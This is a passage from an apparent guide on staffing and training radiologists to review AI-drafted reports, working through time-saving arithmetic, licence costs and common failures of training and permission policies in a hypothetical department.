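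If the true saving is only 7.5 seconds, even the full-time reader would save 18 hours. If the policy requires a recorded first read that takes 30 seconds, the tool would save no time. The department might still want the tool because it catches findings that radiologists miss, but should then give the hospital that reason instead of promising to save time.

These sums also exclude licence, installation and maintenance costs. Diagnostic Imaging's *Seven takeaways from a new guidance on AI implementation in radiology* quotes a warning from Langlotz and colleagues that a health system may ask the radiology group to pay some or all of the cost if it thinks AI improves only radiologists' efficiency or accuracy. The saved time is also hard to use because it comes in 29-second pieces.

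### How policies fail

Some policies treat attendance as evidence of competence. KHI accepts a signed form or even an email as proof of training, if the hospital can produce it for an audit. A training record with dates but no scores suggests this problem, as does a test that nobody has ever failed. With a pass mark of 18 out of 20, about 13 of 40 reviewers would fail at the first attempt even if each caught 90% of errors in the long run. If all 40 passed, it's more likely that the test was too easy or the answers had circulated than that the reviewers were exceptionally good.

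Departments should use vendors as teachers because they know their products well, but problems arise when nobody else teaches. A super user who has seen only the vendor's demonstration can't tell colleagues how the tool performed on the hospital's own portable films. A manager can check for this by asking three reviewers what the tool got wrong in local acceptance testing. If none of them knows, their training probably came from the vendor alone.

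Reading targets can undo good training. Drafted films took 160 seconds on average at Northwestern. If managers assumed that each draft saves a minute and cut the time allowed per film from 189 seconds to 129, a reviewer working at the Northwestern average would be 31 seconds short on every film, or about 21 minutes over 40 films. Her search of the image would be the easiest step to shorten, because nobody could tell from the signed report that she had rushed it. Rushing might be visible in the system's log, as more drafts signed within seconds of opening towards the end of a shift. If so, the department should check whether its random audit also finds more missed errors on busy shifts.

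Permission that never lapses is the easiest failure to find. The department can compare the AI version each reviewer was last tested on with the one now in use, and look for people on the permission list who have left or haven't opened a draft for months. The usual cause may be a lack of staff rather than a badly written rule. According to *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*, most radiology departments lack the people and infrastructure to keep evaluating the AI they already use. If nobody in the invented department has paid time to run the audit and update the list, the 12-month expiry will either be ignored or end everyone's permission at once.
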